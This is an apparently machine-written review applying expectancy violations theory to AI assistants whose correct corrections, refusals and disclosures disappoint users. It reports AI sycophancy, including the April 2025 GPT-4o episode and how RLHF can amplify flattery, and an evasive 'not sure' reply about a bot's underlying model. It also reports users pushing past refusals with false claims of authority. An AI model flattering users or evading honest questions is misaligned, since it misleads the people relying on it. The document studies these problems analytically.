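# When correct assistant behaviour violates user expectations and weakens cooperation

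## When a correct answer is not the expected one

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude sometimes gives the right reply and still loses the user's trust or help, because the user expected a different one. Communication researchers have studied the same problem between people since the 1970s, chiefly through expectancy violations theory. Judee Burgoon, who proposed the theory, argued that people notice unexpected behaviour, interpret it, and respond partly according to how rewarding they find the other person. Other researchers have since applied the theory to chatbots, robots and language models.

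Suppose a man who wants to open a coffee cart pastes his business plan into a chatbot and asks what it thinks, hoping to hear that the plan is good. He expects to sell 80 cups a day at $4, 25 days a month, which brings in $8,000. He lists $5,500 in monthly costs, leaving a profit of $2,500. The assistant replies that he has left out the barista, whose wages of $3,200 turn the profit into a loss of $700, and asks how many hours he could work at the cart himself. He types a short thank-you and closes the window. The assistant's arithmetic is right, but the man never says how many hours he could work, and the plan's viability depends on that.

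### What makes a reply correct

Here, a reply is correct when it meets a standard that does not depend on the user's reaction, such as accuracy, honesty or the rules a developer publishes for its models. The coffee-cart reply meets all three standards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls for an assistant that critiques someone's work to act as a "firm sounding board" and forbids even white lies told to spare someone's feelings. One of its examples compares two warm replies to a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. It accepts the reply that mentions the pattern and marks the other as a violation.

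Outsiders can check whether a model follows rules like these without asking users how its replies felt. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a public reference for people who want to understand or criticise its approach. *SpecEval* (2025) evaluates models against their developers' published specifications and reports that significant gaps remain between the specifications and the models' behaviour.

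The standards can conflict. In another of OpenAI's examples from October 2025, a developer tells a bot named Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks about this directly, OpenAI counts a reply in which Fred is "not sure" as compliant, although that reply fails any plain test of honesty. The rules also change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company adopted a new refusal style in September 2025, which it expected to make replies more helpful and transparent near safety limits. In August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Anyone who claims that an assistant behaved correctly therefore has to say which standard they are using, and sometimes its date.

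### Two meanings of "expect"

A predictive expectation is what a person thinks the other party will do, and a prescriptive expectation is what the person thinks the other party ought to do. English uses "expect" for both, which causes confusion in this literature. The textbook site A First Look uses the predictive sense, defining expectancy as what people predict, whether or not they want it. In *Nonverbal Expectancies and the Evaluative Consequences of Violations*, Burgoon and Walther made a similar distinction when they showed photographs to 622 respondents and measured how expected a given touch, distance or posture was separately from how people evaluated it.

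The two kinds of expectation, what a user predicts an assistant will do and what the user thinks it should do, often differ. Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to get into her husband's email account. She has tried this before and predicts a refusal, but still resents it because she thinks her reasons are good enough for the assistant to help. Or suppose a student pastes in a proof, expecting congratulations, and the assistant points out that the third step divides by zero. The correction surprises him, but he thinks an assistant should point out such errors and is glad to know before handing in the proof.

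Real users describe being in the student's position. In the interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), one participant complained that ChatGPT "just tells me what I want to hear", and found this uncomfortable. Another had noticed that the AI sometimes agreed with them even when they were wrong, whereas a person would object. Both had come to predict agreement but wanted something else.

What people expect also depends on who is answering. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), crowdworkers judged what kind of reply the writer of a message would expect. For one set of messages that implicitly sought validation, they chose emotional support in 94% of judgments when a human would reply and 58% when an AI would. The language models' assumptions about their users followed the pattern for human replies. A developer who infers from human conversation how much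 reassurance people want from an assistant will probably overestimate it, though 58% is still a majority.

Two studies that both report an effect of expectations may have asked people quite different questions. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants rate replies to sensitive requests. They asked how well each reply matched participants' expectations and what the model should have done, and labelled the second, prescriptive question "expectation".

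An expectation violation is behaviour that differs noticeably from what the person expected, for better or worse. The term does not imply blame, and it covers both the student's pleasant surprise and the woman's refusal.

### Four combinations

A reply can be correct or incorrect, and it can meet the user's expectations or depart from them.

| | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A user asks for the capital of Australia and gets Canberra. | A man hopes for praise of his business plan and learns that it omits the wages. |
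| Incorrect | A user foresees praise for a weak essay and gets it. | A user asks for a court ruling on a point of law and gets an invented one. |

This section covers correct replies that differ from what the user predicts or from what the user thinks the assistant should do. The refusal about the email account is one example. The woman saw it coming, but it went against what she thought the assistant ought to do. The student's proof is another example, though it did not weaken the student's cooperation. This section therefore needs to explain why only some of these replies make users less cooperative.

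Plain error is a separate and common problem. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai and found friction, meaning any event that impedes or slows the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. The model alone caused the friction in 38.6% of those cases, mostly because a task was beyond its abilities or because it made something up. Users alone caused it in 19.4%, nearly always with a vague request, and in the other 42.0% a vague request led the model to misread what the user meant. A justified refusal would also slow a user down, but these figures don't separate out correct replies that users did not want, so they can't be used to estimate how often such replies occur.

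A coding scheme in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) comes closer to covering correct answers that users don't expect. Besides labels for technical failure and misinterpretation, it has one for "expectation mismatch", which covers plausible output that departs from the user's assumed workflow, conventions or mental model of the task. However, its label for refusals applies when a model turns down a reasonable request or adds too many caveats, so it doesn't cover warranted refusals.

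Sycophancy is nearly the opposite of this report's subject. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as a tendency to affirm the user's stance even against factual accuracy or sound judgment. The definition excludes failures that would arise whatever the user believed, so an assistant that gets a sum wrong is sycophantic only if it does so because the user suggested the wrong total. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, led to a well-known series of sycophantic replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records that the model praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". OpenAI rolled back the update, and Futurism later described ChatGPT challenging a Reddit user's proposal to find jars for people who own spare lids.

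People tend to prefer assistants that flatter them, which puts correct replies at a disadvantage. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic assistant higher on quality and trust than a non-sycophantic one, and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic assistant also left them less willing to repair the personal conflict under discussion, by 28% in a hypothetical chat and 10% in a live one.

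Ordinary dissatisfaction is the last related problem to distinguish from this one. Users dislike replies that are slow, long-winded or full of bullet points, but a developer can fix these problems without changing what the assistant tells users. A shorter message would not have made the man with the coffee cart any happier, because it would still have told him about the missing wages.

### Refusal, correction, admitted doubt and disclosure

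Most of the research concerns four situations. One is refusal, in which the assistant declines all or part of a request, usually because a rule forbids it or the risk is too high. It may refuse bluntly, give a reason or offer an alternative. It may also give general information and withhold the specifics without saying so, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance.

In a correction, the assistant contradicts something the user believes or points out a flaw in something the user made. Examples include the coffee-cart reply and an answer that rejects a false assumption in the user's question.

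An assistant admits doubt by hedging, asking for missing information or saying that it does not know. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged one but prefers no answer to a wrong one. Saying "I don't know" can therefore be the best reply available and still disappoint a user who came for an answer.

Disclosure means the assistant tells a person that they are dealing with a machine. This may surprise a customer who thought they were talking to a human agent, and it may jar someone who knew this but had stopped thinking about it during a long personal conversation.

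### What counts as lost cooperation

Cooperation is what the user does to make the interaction work: giving information, weighing advice, accepting a correction that holds up, and continuing in good faith. The following outcomes count as a loss of it:

- The user stops supplying information, or gives vague or minimal answers.
- The user leaves a question unanswered or breaks off before the task is done.
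- The user dismisses a correction without considering it.
- The user discounts the assistant's later advice, including advice that is sound.
- The user tries to get past a refusal with invented urgency or a false claim of authority.
- The user gives up the assistant for that kind of task.

Researchers can observe several of these directly. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) describes 336 conversations between twelve people and PITCH, an agent that prompts its users to plan and review their day. In 109 of them (32.4%), the participant left the last message unanswered. Skipped questions and irrelevant answers averaged 5.1%, and minimal or vague replies 2.9%. Silence is hard to interpret, though, because PITCH sometimes changed topic so quickly that a participant may have had no chance to reply, and inexperienced users in *Feedback by Design* often abandoned a conversation because they did not know they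 could tell the assistant what was wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) measures the effect on later advice more directly, by testing whether people accept an assistant's recommendations after a phase in which it either always advised them or sometimes withheld advice.

Users who argue with the assistant are usually cooperating. Shao and colleagues found that users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of conversations with friction, and that 81.5% of the conversations in which users challenged the model's reasoning had a productive outcome. But their "active" category also includes users who press past a refusal with emotional appeals or claims of authority, so being active does not by itself show good faith. They also could not observe the users who matter most here, those who left the chat altogether.

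A user who gives a reply a low rating may still cooperate. The man with the coffee cart might have clicked thumbs-down and then added the wages to his spreadsheet, in which case the correction would have succeeded. He might also have rated the reply highly and changed nothing. Ratings still matter because developers train assistants on them.

### How ratings become training

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then adjusts it towards replies that people prefer through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores each reply. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the replies' scores. Equal scores mean even odds,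 and a one-point lead means that people choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Shapira and colleagues write the ideal result as the original probability of each reply multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β is how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the original model praises a flawed plan half the time and corrects it half the time, and praise scores one point higher. The trained model praises the plan 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 2. If the original model almost never praised such plans, the same training would change it very little. A developer can also favour the same replies without this training, by generating several replies to each prompt and sending the user the one with the highest score.

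This procedure doesn't check the coffee-cart arithmetic. If raters tend to mark down an unwelcome correction, the reward model learns to do the same. Developers therefore combine ratings with rules. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it starts from the principles in its Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach models how to apply them. The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on those thumbs ratings, and OpenAI came to believe that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Reward models also don't reliably match what users prefer. Those that Zheng and colleagues tested often gave partial compliance the lowest score of any refusal, although participants preferred it to the others.

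## Expectancy violations theory and its predictions

Expectancy violations theory began as an account of how close people stand when they talk. In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the distances Americans keep from each other into four zones, from intimate (under 18 inches) to public (12 to 25 feet). He advised people to learn which distance others expect and to keep to it. Judee Burgoon argued, in a model she introduced in 1976 and tested in 1978, that people whom others find rewarding can sometimes do better by breaking a distance norm than by following it.

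Em Griffin, a communication scholar, applied the early model to his own experience in a textbook chapter, *Expectancy Violations Theory*. Four students had come to him with requests during a class break, each standing closer or farther away than the two and a half to six feet he expected.

| Student and distance | Griffin's opinion of the student | Forecast of the early model | Griffin's answer |
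|---|---|---|---|
| Andre, under 1 foot | Brilliant | No, because he came threateningly close | Yes, to a scholarship endorsement |
| Belinda, 2 feet | Clever and sarcastic | No, because closeness drew attention to a bad relationship | No, to help with a term paper |
| Charlie, 7 feet | Pleasant, but careless about the course | Yes, because an unrewarding person does best to stand back | No, to a game of water polo |
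| Dawn, across the room | Warm and admiring | No, because a rewarding person should come close | Yes, to lunch |

One in four of the model's predictions was correct. Burgoon's early experiments also gave her reasons to revise it. She had assumed that each person has a "threat threshold", a boundary around the body that triggers fight or flight when an uninvited person crosses it. Repeated experiments found no such boundary, and she dropped the idea.

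She had also assumed that a violation arouses people physiologically and that this arousal produces the later effects. Glenn Sparks and John Greene objected in 1992 that self-reports are not a valid measure of arousal. According to McGraw Hill's *Expectancy Violations Theory*, a companion page to another textbook, Burgoon and her colleague Beth Le Poire replied that the critics had misrepresented the aims of the research and that their own approach suited such a complex concept. Burgoon now treats arousal as a side effect, so the rest of the theory no longer depends on this dispute.

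By the mid-1980s Burgoon had concluded that the distance between people works together with touch, eye contact, facial expression and posture, and that studying distance alone made little sense. She later extended the theory to what people say as well as how they behave, and dropped the word "nonverbal" from its name. *Interpersonal expectations, expectancy violations, and emotional communication* (Burgoon, 1993) applied the theory to the expression of emotion. Only this broader version can apply to an assistant in a chat window, because the assistant has no body.

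### From expectation to response

People first predict how someone will behave, drawing on three sources. The first is the communicator's age, looks, personality and way of talking. The second is the relationship, including how familiar the two people are, how much they like each other and who has higher status. The third is the context, meaning the culture and the setting. Aimee Miller-Ott and Lynne Kelly found that most people see it as a violation when a close friend starts using a phone during an intimate conversation, but not when the two are just hanging out. Similarly, a user might expect a joke from a general chatbot but be startled by one from a bank's assistant.

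*Why expectations do or do not change after expectation violation* (Pinquart, Endres and colleagues, 2021) compares seven models of how people cope when events contradict their expectations. It describes expectations in Burgoon's theory as covering both what people predict others will do and what they think others ought to do, which allows them to place behaviour on a scale from good to bad.

People allow one another some leeway, so a small departure from expected behaviour may go unnoticed. A larger one shifts their attention from the topic to the other person and what the act meant. If an assistant that normally answers in several friendly paragraphs replies with a single "No", the user will probably stop thinking about the original question for a moment and wonder why the assistant was so brief.

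The person then interprets the act and judges it. Violation valence is how good or bad the unexpected act seems, regardless of who does it. When nearly everyone agrees on what an act means, the theory implies that it is best to do more of it than people expect if they like it, and less if they dislike it. Burgoon found this pattern when she asked married people how much intimate conversation they expected from their partners and how much they got. Those who got about as much as they expected were moderately satisfied with their marriages, and those who got more were highly satisfied.

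Communicator reward valence is a judgment of the person, not of the act. It combines the good and bad qualities the communicator brings to the encounter with what the communicator could do for or to the other person in future. Status, ability, good looks and signs of liking raise it. For an assistant, the likely factors are how useful it has been, how pleasant it is to talk to, and how much the user still needs from it.

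In Burgoon's summary of the theory, reward valence matters most when an act is ambiguous, meaning that people could read it in several ways, some better than others. The recipient then interprets the act based on what they think of the communicator. Someone who gets an unexpected touch on the arm may take it as warmth if they like the person and as an attempt to dominate if they don't. When people agree on what an act means and whether it is good, Burgoon expects it to have similar effects whoever does it. The act should generally matter more than the person. Griffin adds an exception for extreme reward valence. For example, a small sign of disinterest can hurt badly when it comes from someone the recipient hopes to date.

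An assistant's refusal can be ambiguous or clear. "I can't help with that" could mean that the assistant suspects the user of something, that it lacks the ability, or that a blanket rule applies. If the assistant gives its reason, the user has less to guess. Partial compliance may be the most ambiguous response, because the user cannot easily tell whether the assistant withheld the specifics or did not know them.

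Pinquart and colleagues, drawing on work by Walid Afifi and Burgoon, list several ways people deal with a violated expectation. They may ignore or discount a minor violation. If it is severe, or the other person keeps doing it, they look for an explanation and decide whether to change their own behaviour. They may then reciprocate, by treating the other person as they have been treated, or compensate, by trying to steer the conversation back to how they think it should go. For example, someone whose partner turns cold can turn cold too, or can become warmer in the hope that the partner will do the same. Later work by Laura Guerrero and Burgoon tied this choice to reward valence. People tend to compensate for bad behaviour by someone they value and to reciprocate it when it comes from someone they don't. The choice makes a large difference to cooperation with an assistant, because a user who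 compensates after a refusal explains what the request was for, while one who reciprocates gives curt answers or leaves.

### The predicted order of outcomes

Putting expectation and evaluation together gives four kinds of behaviour, which the theory ranks from the best outcome for the communicator to the worst:

1. A positive violation is better than the person expected. The student who expected congratulations on a proof, and was glad to learn that it divided by zero, met one.
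2. A positive confirmation is good behaviour that the person foresaw, such as a clear answer from an assistant that always gives clear answers.
3. A negative confirmation is bad behaviour that the person foresaw. To the woman who wanted to get into her husband's email account, the refusal was bad and came as no surprise.
4. A negative violation is worse than the person expected. The man with the coffee cart hoped for praise and learned that his plan would lose money.

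All four example replies are correct, and "good" and "bad" describe only how the recipient evaluates them. If the ranking holds, the same correct refusal should do less damage to a user who expected it than to one who did not, so a developer could reduce the damage by telling people in advance what an assistant will decline to do.

That advice depends on the bottom half of the ranking, which has less support than the top half. Burgoon's married respondents were happier when they had more conversation than they had expected, which fits the top half. But when Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2016) tested the theory on animated on-screen characters in *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory*, they found that negative violations were no worse than negative confirmations.

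### Experiments on people

Burgoon (1978), in *A Communication Model of Personal Space Violations*, tested five hypotheses about distance and reported that the results generally supported the model. Among communicators who broke the distance norm, rewarding ones got better outcomes than punishing ones. Outcomes also followed a curve as distance changed, instead of steadily rising or falling. Griffin's textbook is more critical, and the outline on its companion site, A First Look, lists the original experiments as failing to confirm the theory. The first comparison in Burgoon's summary is weak because people probably respond better to someone they like at any distance. To show that a violation helps, a researcher has to compare a rewarding person who breaks the norm with an equally rewarding person who keeps it.

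Burgoon and Jerold Hale made that comparison in 1988. They had 82 pairs of friends or strangers hold discussions, with friends as the more rewarding communicators. One member of each pair secretly followed instructions to behave as usual, to move closer and act more involved, or to move away and act distant and unreceptive. According to *Nonverbal Behaviors and Social Rewards*, a teaching summary of the experiment, Burgoon and Hale expected extra closeness to help friends and harm strangers, and coldness to harm both. Coldness did lower the ratings of both groups. The prediction that closeness would affect friends and strangers differently did not hold, since extra closeness did not raise friends' ratings or markedly lower strangers' ratings.

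In 1989 Burgoon and three colleagues reported two experiments on conversational involvement, or how engaged a person seems in a conversation. In one, 51 pairs held a ten-minute interview and then rated each other on several measures of reward valence. The researchers then randomly chose one member of each pair to act as their confederate in another interview and be either much more or much less involved than before. In the other experiment, 60 pairs discussed a problem at length. This time the researchers set the confederate's reward valence through physical attractiveness, status and task expertise, and the confederate either changed involvement or did not.

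The changes worked as violations because participants found them unexpected, arousing and distracting. Participants took high involvement as a sign of affection, receptiveness, similarity, dominance and composure, and low involvement as a sign of the opposite. Highly involved confederates were also more attractive, credible and persuasive than uninvolved ones, whether they were rewarding or unrewarding. Of the interpretations measured, reward valence affected only how formal the confederate seemed.

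Burgoon and her colleagues had predicted that involvement would help both kinds of communicator. Involvement shows in many cues at once, so it leaves little doubt about its meaning, and reward valence should matter mainly where there is doubt. The result therefore fits the theory. But the best-known part of the theory is that popular people are judged less harshly when they violate expectations, and popularity made almost no difference in two experiments designed to detect that effect.

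In an experiment Burgoon ran in 1992, people working on a problem together almost always welcomed an unexpected touch, whatever the status, gender or attractiveness of the person who touched them. An effect of these traits should have been easier to find with touch, because her early work suggested that people often find an unexpected touch ambiguous. Griffin reports that Burgoon has found few nonverbal acts that stay ambiguous once people see them in context. For example, a touch on the arm with a forward lean and a direct gaze looks to almost everyone like interest in the conversation.

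The predicted effect did appear with a more ambiguous violation, an unanswered email. Kalman and Rafaeli, in *Online Pauses and Silence*, asked managers to evaluate job candidates who replied to an email after a day, after two weeks, or not at all for more than a month. As the theory predicted, the candidate's reward valence changed how the delay affected managers' evaluations, including their ratings of the candidate's credibility and attractiveness. A conference paper on the same design, *Chronemic Nonverbal Expectancy Violations in Written Computer-Mediated Communication*, reports 55 participants, who rated a candidate from a written description. Silence fits Burgoon's condition well because it can mean rudeness, illness or a lost message. It is also closer to chatting with an assistant than standing distance is, since the participants had only text and timing to go on. However, none of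 the participants had an email of their own ignored.

Most of these experiments changed what the communicator did. Burgoon and Le Poire (1993), in *Effects of Communication Expectancies, Actual Communication, and Expectancy Disconfirmation*, also changed what participants expected. Before a problem-solving discussion, they led participants to expect good or bad things of a partner, both as a person and as a communicator. The partner, a confederate, then acted either pleasant and involved or unpleasant and uninvolved. This design can separate the effect of bad behaviour from that of surprise, because some participants expected the behaviour they got and others did not.

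All three hypotheses received at least partial support. Unpleasant behaviour made the partner seem less credible, attractive and rewarding. What participants had heard about the partner beforehand still influenced their judgments after the conversation. Behaviour that contradicted expectations changed those judgments more than behaviour that confirmed them, especially when participants had started with a high opinion of the partner. A surprise may therefore change people's judgments of an assistant more when they already like it, for better or worse.

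There are competing theories of the same behaviour. *The exchange of nonverbal intimacy* (Andersen and Andersen, 1984) reviewed six approaches, two of them based on expectations and norms. In 1998 Peter Andersen and three colleagues tested how well three leading theories predicted people's responses to closeness, touch, gaze and similar signals. None was always right, but Burgoon's did better than the other two.

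The literature on expectancy violations theory is large but inconclusive. Pinquart and colleagues' search of a psychology database turned up 102 papers on the theory, more than on any other model it found. Their review of how people keep or change their expectations found that most studies test a single process and that nobody had yet tested any of the seven models in full. In experiments, people repeatedly respond to the quality of the behaviour itself. There is much less evidence that the communicator's reward valence changes the response, and it comes mainly from acts that are hard to interpret.

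### Interaction adaptation theory

Burgoon also came to see that her theory covered only one person's reaction to one unexpected act, whereas people in real conversations constantly adjust to each other, most often by reciprocating. She and two former students, Lesa Stern and Leesa Dillman, developed interaction adaptation theory and published it as a book in 1995.

Under this theory, each person enters a conversation with an "interaction position" made up of three things. Requirements are basic needs such as safety, belonging and self-respect. Expectations are what the person thinks will happen, and desires are what the person would like to happen. The person compares this position with what the other party does, and tends to reciprocate or move towards the behaviour if it is better than the position, and to compensate or pull away if it is worse.

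Someone who asks an assistant for help with a tax form the night before the deadline needs to avoid a fine and feeling foolish, expects usable instructions, and would like a little sympathy. If the assistant gives clear steps and mentions that the form confuses many people, it has done better than his position, and he will probably answer its questions fully and in a friendly tone. If it only tells him to consult an accountant, it has done worse. He may compensate by explaining that no accountant is open at eleven at night, or he may give up on the assistant.

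Separating desires from expectations helps explain cases in which a reply disappoints a user without surprising them. The woman with the email account predicted the assistant's reply but wanted a different one, so her interaction position was better than the reply she got. The theory's weakness is that it gives no exact weights to needs, expectations and desires. Needs generally come first, but if a reply meets a user's needs, matches his predictions and disappoints his hopes, a researcher cannot calculate whether it is better or worse than his interaction position.

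*The effects of expectancies and actual communication* reports an experiment, guided by this theory, that led participants to expect pleasant or unpleasant communication and then varied how involved their partner actually was. Participants who expected unpleasantness and got high involvement had the greatest desire to meet the partner again. With a female confederate, participants were also the most physically engaged when they expected unpleasant communication, as though to compensate in advance for it. Low expectations therefore did not make people withdraw, although one might have feared that effect for an assistant with a poor reputation.

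### A refusal by a liked and a disliked assistant

Four other theories deal with unexpected behaviour, and one case shows where they disagree with Burgoon's. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to write to her landlord in the name of a lawyer she has not hired. The assistant replies, "I can't help with that letter." The refusal is correct by the standard of honesty. In one version, she has used the assistant for months and likes it. In the other, she finds it curt and often wrong, and uses it only because it came with her phone.

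Under expectancy violations theory, the tenant's feelings about the assistant affect how she interprets an ambiguous refusal. If she likes the assistant, she may think it is trying to keep her out of trouble, and she might then ask what kind of letter it could write. If she dislikes it, she is more likely to take the refusal as an accusation or another failure. Explaining that a letter in a lawyer's name could expose her to a fraud complaint makes the refusal less ambiguous, so it should matter less whether she likes the assistant. The theory therefore predicts an advantage for the liked assistant, mostly when the refusal is unexplained.

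However, liking the assistant also affects what she expects. Months of good help lead her to expect more help, so a refusal from the liked assistant departs further from what she expects and may shock her more. *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making* found both effects in a bargaining game between people. Participants rejected low offers more often when they came from people they expected to be generous. In a later round, however, participants allocated more money to the people they had expected to be generous, regardless of how those people had behaved. A liked assistant could likewise face more anger when it refuses and more goodwill afterwards. Burgoon's theory allows for both effects but does not specify how strong each is.

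Expectation confirmation theory comes from Richard Oliver's research on consumer satisfaction. It holds that the difference between how a product performs and how customers expected it to perform helps to determine whether they are satisfied and use it again. Suppose the tenant expects helpfulness of 9 out of 10 from the assistant she likes and 4 from the one she dislikes, and rates the refusal at 2 in both cases. The shortfalls are 7 and 2, so the liked assistant disappoints her more. Her liking doesn't protect the assistant, because it doesn't change how she interprets the refusal. Pinquart and colleagues describe later versions of the theory in which customers accept a range of performance as close enough, or see an ambiguous product as nearer to their expectations than it was. That could soften a small disappointment, but a flat refusal falls far short of expectations and is harder to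 explain away.

The script theory that Roger Schank and Robert Abelson developed in the 1970s does not take liking into account. A script is a familiar sequence of actions for a known kind of situation. In a restaurant, for example, people sit down, order, eat and pay. The script for getting a letter from an assistant is short: the user asks and the assistant writes. Both refusals interrupt it at the same point, and the tenant will probably try to resume it by rephrasing the request. A script that included refusal as a normal step would help. People seldom take offence when a pharmacist asks for a prescription, because they know that step. If the disliked assistant has refused her often, she may already have learned such a script for it, and its refusal would disturb her less.

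Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory deals with how speakers word things that might offend. They argued that people want others to approve of them and to leave them free to act, and they called these wants "face". A refusal threatens both, since it turns down what the tenant wants and can imply that she is dishonest. They expressed the weight of such a threat as W = D + P + R, where D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious the culture considers that kind of imposition. The heavier the threat, the more the speaker needs to soften it. If months of use have made the tenant feel closer to the liked assistant, D is smaller and she should tolerate a blunter refusal from it. But liking an assistant is not the same as feeling close to it, and either assistant could soften its refusal by apologising, giving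 a reason or offering to write the letter in her own name.

Language expectancy theory, which Michael Burgoon and others developed for persuasive messages, makes a similar point about bluntness. AURA Lab's *Language Expectancy Theory* summarises experiments in which credible speakers were more persuasive when they used intense language, while speakers with little credibility did better with restraint. An assistant that the tenant trusts could say firmly that the letter is a bad idea, while one that the tenant trusts less should put it more mildly. The theory does not specify exactly when forceful language stops helping and starts to offend.

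Giving a reason for the refusal would help to distinguish these theories. Under Burgoon's theory, a clear reason should help the disliked assistant most, since the tenant would otherwise have assumed a hostile one. Politeness theory predicts some benefit for both assistants. A reason that leaves the tenant without a letter does little to improve performance, the focus of expectation confirmation theory, or to complete the script. An offer to write the letter in her own name would do both, so an experimenter who adds a reason and an alternative together could not tell which theory the improvement supports.

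### Is the theory circular?

Suppose a user thanks an assistant for an unexpected correction, and a researcher concludes from the thanks that the correction was a positive violation. It would then be circular to explain the thanks by saying that positive violations please people, because the thanks were the only evidence that the violation was positive. If the user had sworn at the assistant, the researcher could have called the same correction a negative violation. Used this way, the theory would be unfalsifiable, because it would fit any reaction.

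Researchers can answer this objection by measuring valence separately from the outcome, as Burgoon and her colleagues often did. In Burgoon and Walther's study, for example, respondents rated photographs, so their ratings could not depend on how a conversation turned out. The researchers also checked whether the communicator's attractiveness, status and gender changed those ratings. In the 1989 interviews, participants rated their partners' reward valence before the confederate did anything unusual. Burgoon and Le Poire created the expectations themselves before the discussion began.

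Measurements like these make the theory testable, and some of its predictions have failed. In a 1988 study, friends gained nothing from extra closeness. Researchers never found the threat threshold. On-screen characters that disappointed people unexpectedly did no worse than those that disappointed them as expected. These failures show that the theory does not fit every result, so the general charge of circularity is wrong.

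A narrower version of the charge, about ambiguity, is harder to answer. After seeing the results, a defender can call an act ambiguous if reward valence made a difference and clear if it did not. Something like this happened with touch. Early work treated it as ambiguous, but once it turned out to please people regardless of who did it, it looked like an act with an agreed meaning. The 1989 experiments are less open to this charge because the researchers predicted beforehand that involvement would help rewarding and unrewarding communicators alike.

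Griffin's example of four students shows the risk of explaining decisions after they are made. He says the revised theory correctly predicts all four of his answers, compared with one for the early model, but he already knew the answers when he applied it. He had said yes to the two students he found rewarding and no to the two he did not. A much simpler theory, that people do favours for those they like, also fits all four answers without using distance. He had no students at a normal distance to compare them with.

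A researcher studying an assistant's refusals could avoid this problem by measuring ambiguity first. One group of people would read a set of refusals and write down what they thought each one meant. Refusals that they interpreted in many different ways would count as ambiguous. Another group would then receive the same refusals from an assistant that had earlier served them well or badly. If the assistant's record mattered as much for the clear refusals as for the ambiguous ones, Burgoon's claim about when reward valence matters would be wrong.

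## Experiments on chatbots that exceed or fall short of expectations

Researchers have been testing expectancy violations theory on chatbots and on-screen agents since the late 1990s. Most of the experiments predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and used much less capable machines. In an early pilot, 70 people ranked items by their value for survival in a desert and then discussed the ranking with a human or with one of five computer partners. Participants found the human partners more expected and judged them more favourably. Human-like features did not make the computers more expected or better liked, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

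### Pleasant and unpleasant surprises

In their 2016 experiment on animated characters, Burgoon and colleagues gave people a decision to work on and varied whether the interface confirmed or violated their expectations. One pleasant surprise was a text transcript alongside a talking character. Agents that surprised people pleasantly scored highly on task attractiveness, meaning how well people thought a partner could get a job done. They scored higher than even the human partners, according to the summary in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025). Participants also felt better understood by agents they judged favourably, and found them more dependable. Unpleasant surprises, however, did no more damage than expected failings.

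An experiment on emotional support found nearly the reverse. In *When a Chatbot Disappoints You*, from City University of Hong Kong, Minjin Rheu and three colleagues labelled a chatbot as an expert or a non-expert. The chatbot then gave participants either generic feedback or feedback that responded to what they had said. Responsive feedback improved people's opinion of the chatbot and made them feel more emotionally validated, whichever label it had. Generic feedback did more harm when it came from the "expert". Under the theory, a surprisingly attentive non-expert should also have done better than an equally attentive expert, but it did not.

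In *I Am Not Your Typical Chatbot*, Hong, Fischer and colleagues (2024) had 204 people talk to an improvising chatbot. Conversations that met expectations left people more satisfied with the chatbot's usefulness than pleasantly surprising ones did, though people enjoyed both about equally. People whose low expectations were met were more satisfied, on both usefulness and enjoyment, than people whose expectations the chatbot violated.

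Burgoon's experiment therefore supports the theory's ranking for good surprises, and the two later experiments support its ranking for bad ones. The different tasks may partly explain these results, because a person confiding a problem has more to lose from an unpleasant surprise than someone ranking options. But the agents and measures also differed, so this is only a guess.

Rheu's result suggests that a modest label can soften later disappointment, but a warning may also have drawbacks. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) found that most participants understood conversational search tools too abstractly to make sense of a particular search. Showing them more of what the agent was doing stabilised expectation violation but lowered their satisfaction.

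### What users believe before they start

Companies sometimes pass a chatbot off as a human employee. In *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions*, Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney (2021) had 175 participants chat with a conversational agent to study how this affects users' judgments. They told some participants that it was a human and others that it was a conversational agent. The agent conversed well with some participants and badly with others. Participants' expectations affected how they evaluated the agent, beyond the effect of how well it performed.

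However, the word "human" changes more than how much skill people expect. It may also make them friendlier, or suspicious if the conversation seems odd. To isolate expectations about skill, an experimenter could tell all participants that they were talking to a machine and vary only the description of its skill.

Prior expectations can influence ratings in two opposite ways. In a contrast effect, someone who expected a brilliant chatbot rates a mediocre one lower than they otherwise would. In an assimilation effect, they rate it higher, because the expectation makes the experience seem better. Expectancy violations theory is mainly about contrast, although Burgoon and Le Poire's experiment, which studied people rather than chatbots, also found signs of assimilation.

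Recent work on language models points towards assimilation. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users answered matching questions before and after using a chatbot, such as whether they expected to find it useful and whether they did. According to the paper's subtitle, users' evaluations reflect expectations more than performance. If so, heavy advertising may raise an assistant's ratings instead of leaving users disappointed. Ratings would also be a poor guide to whether a reply was good.

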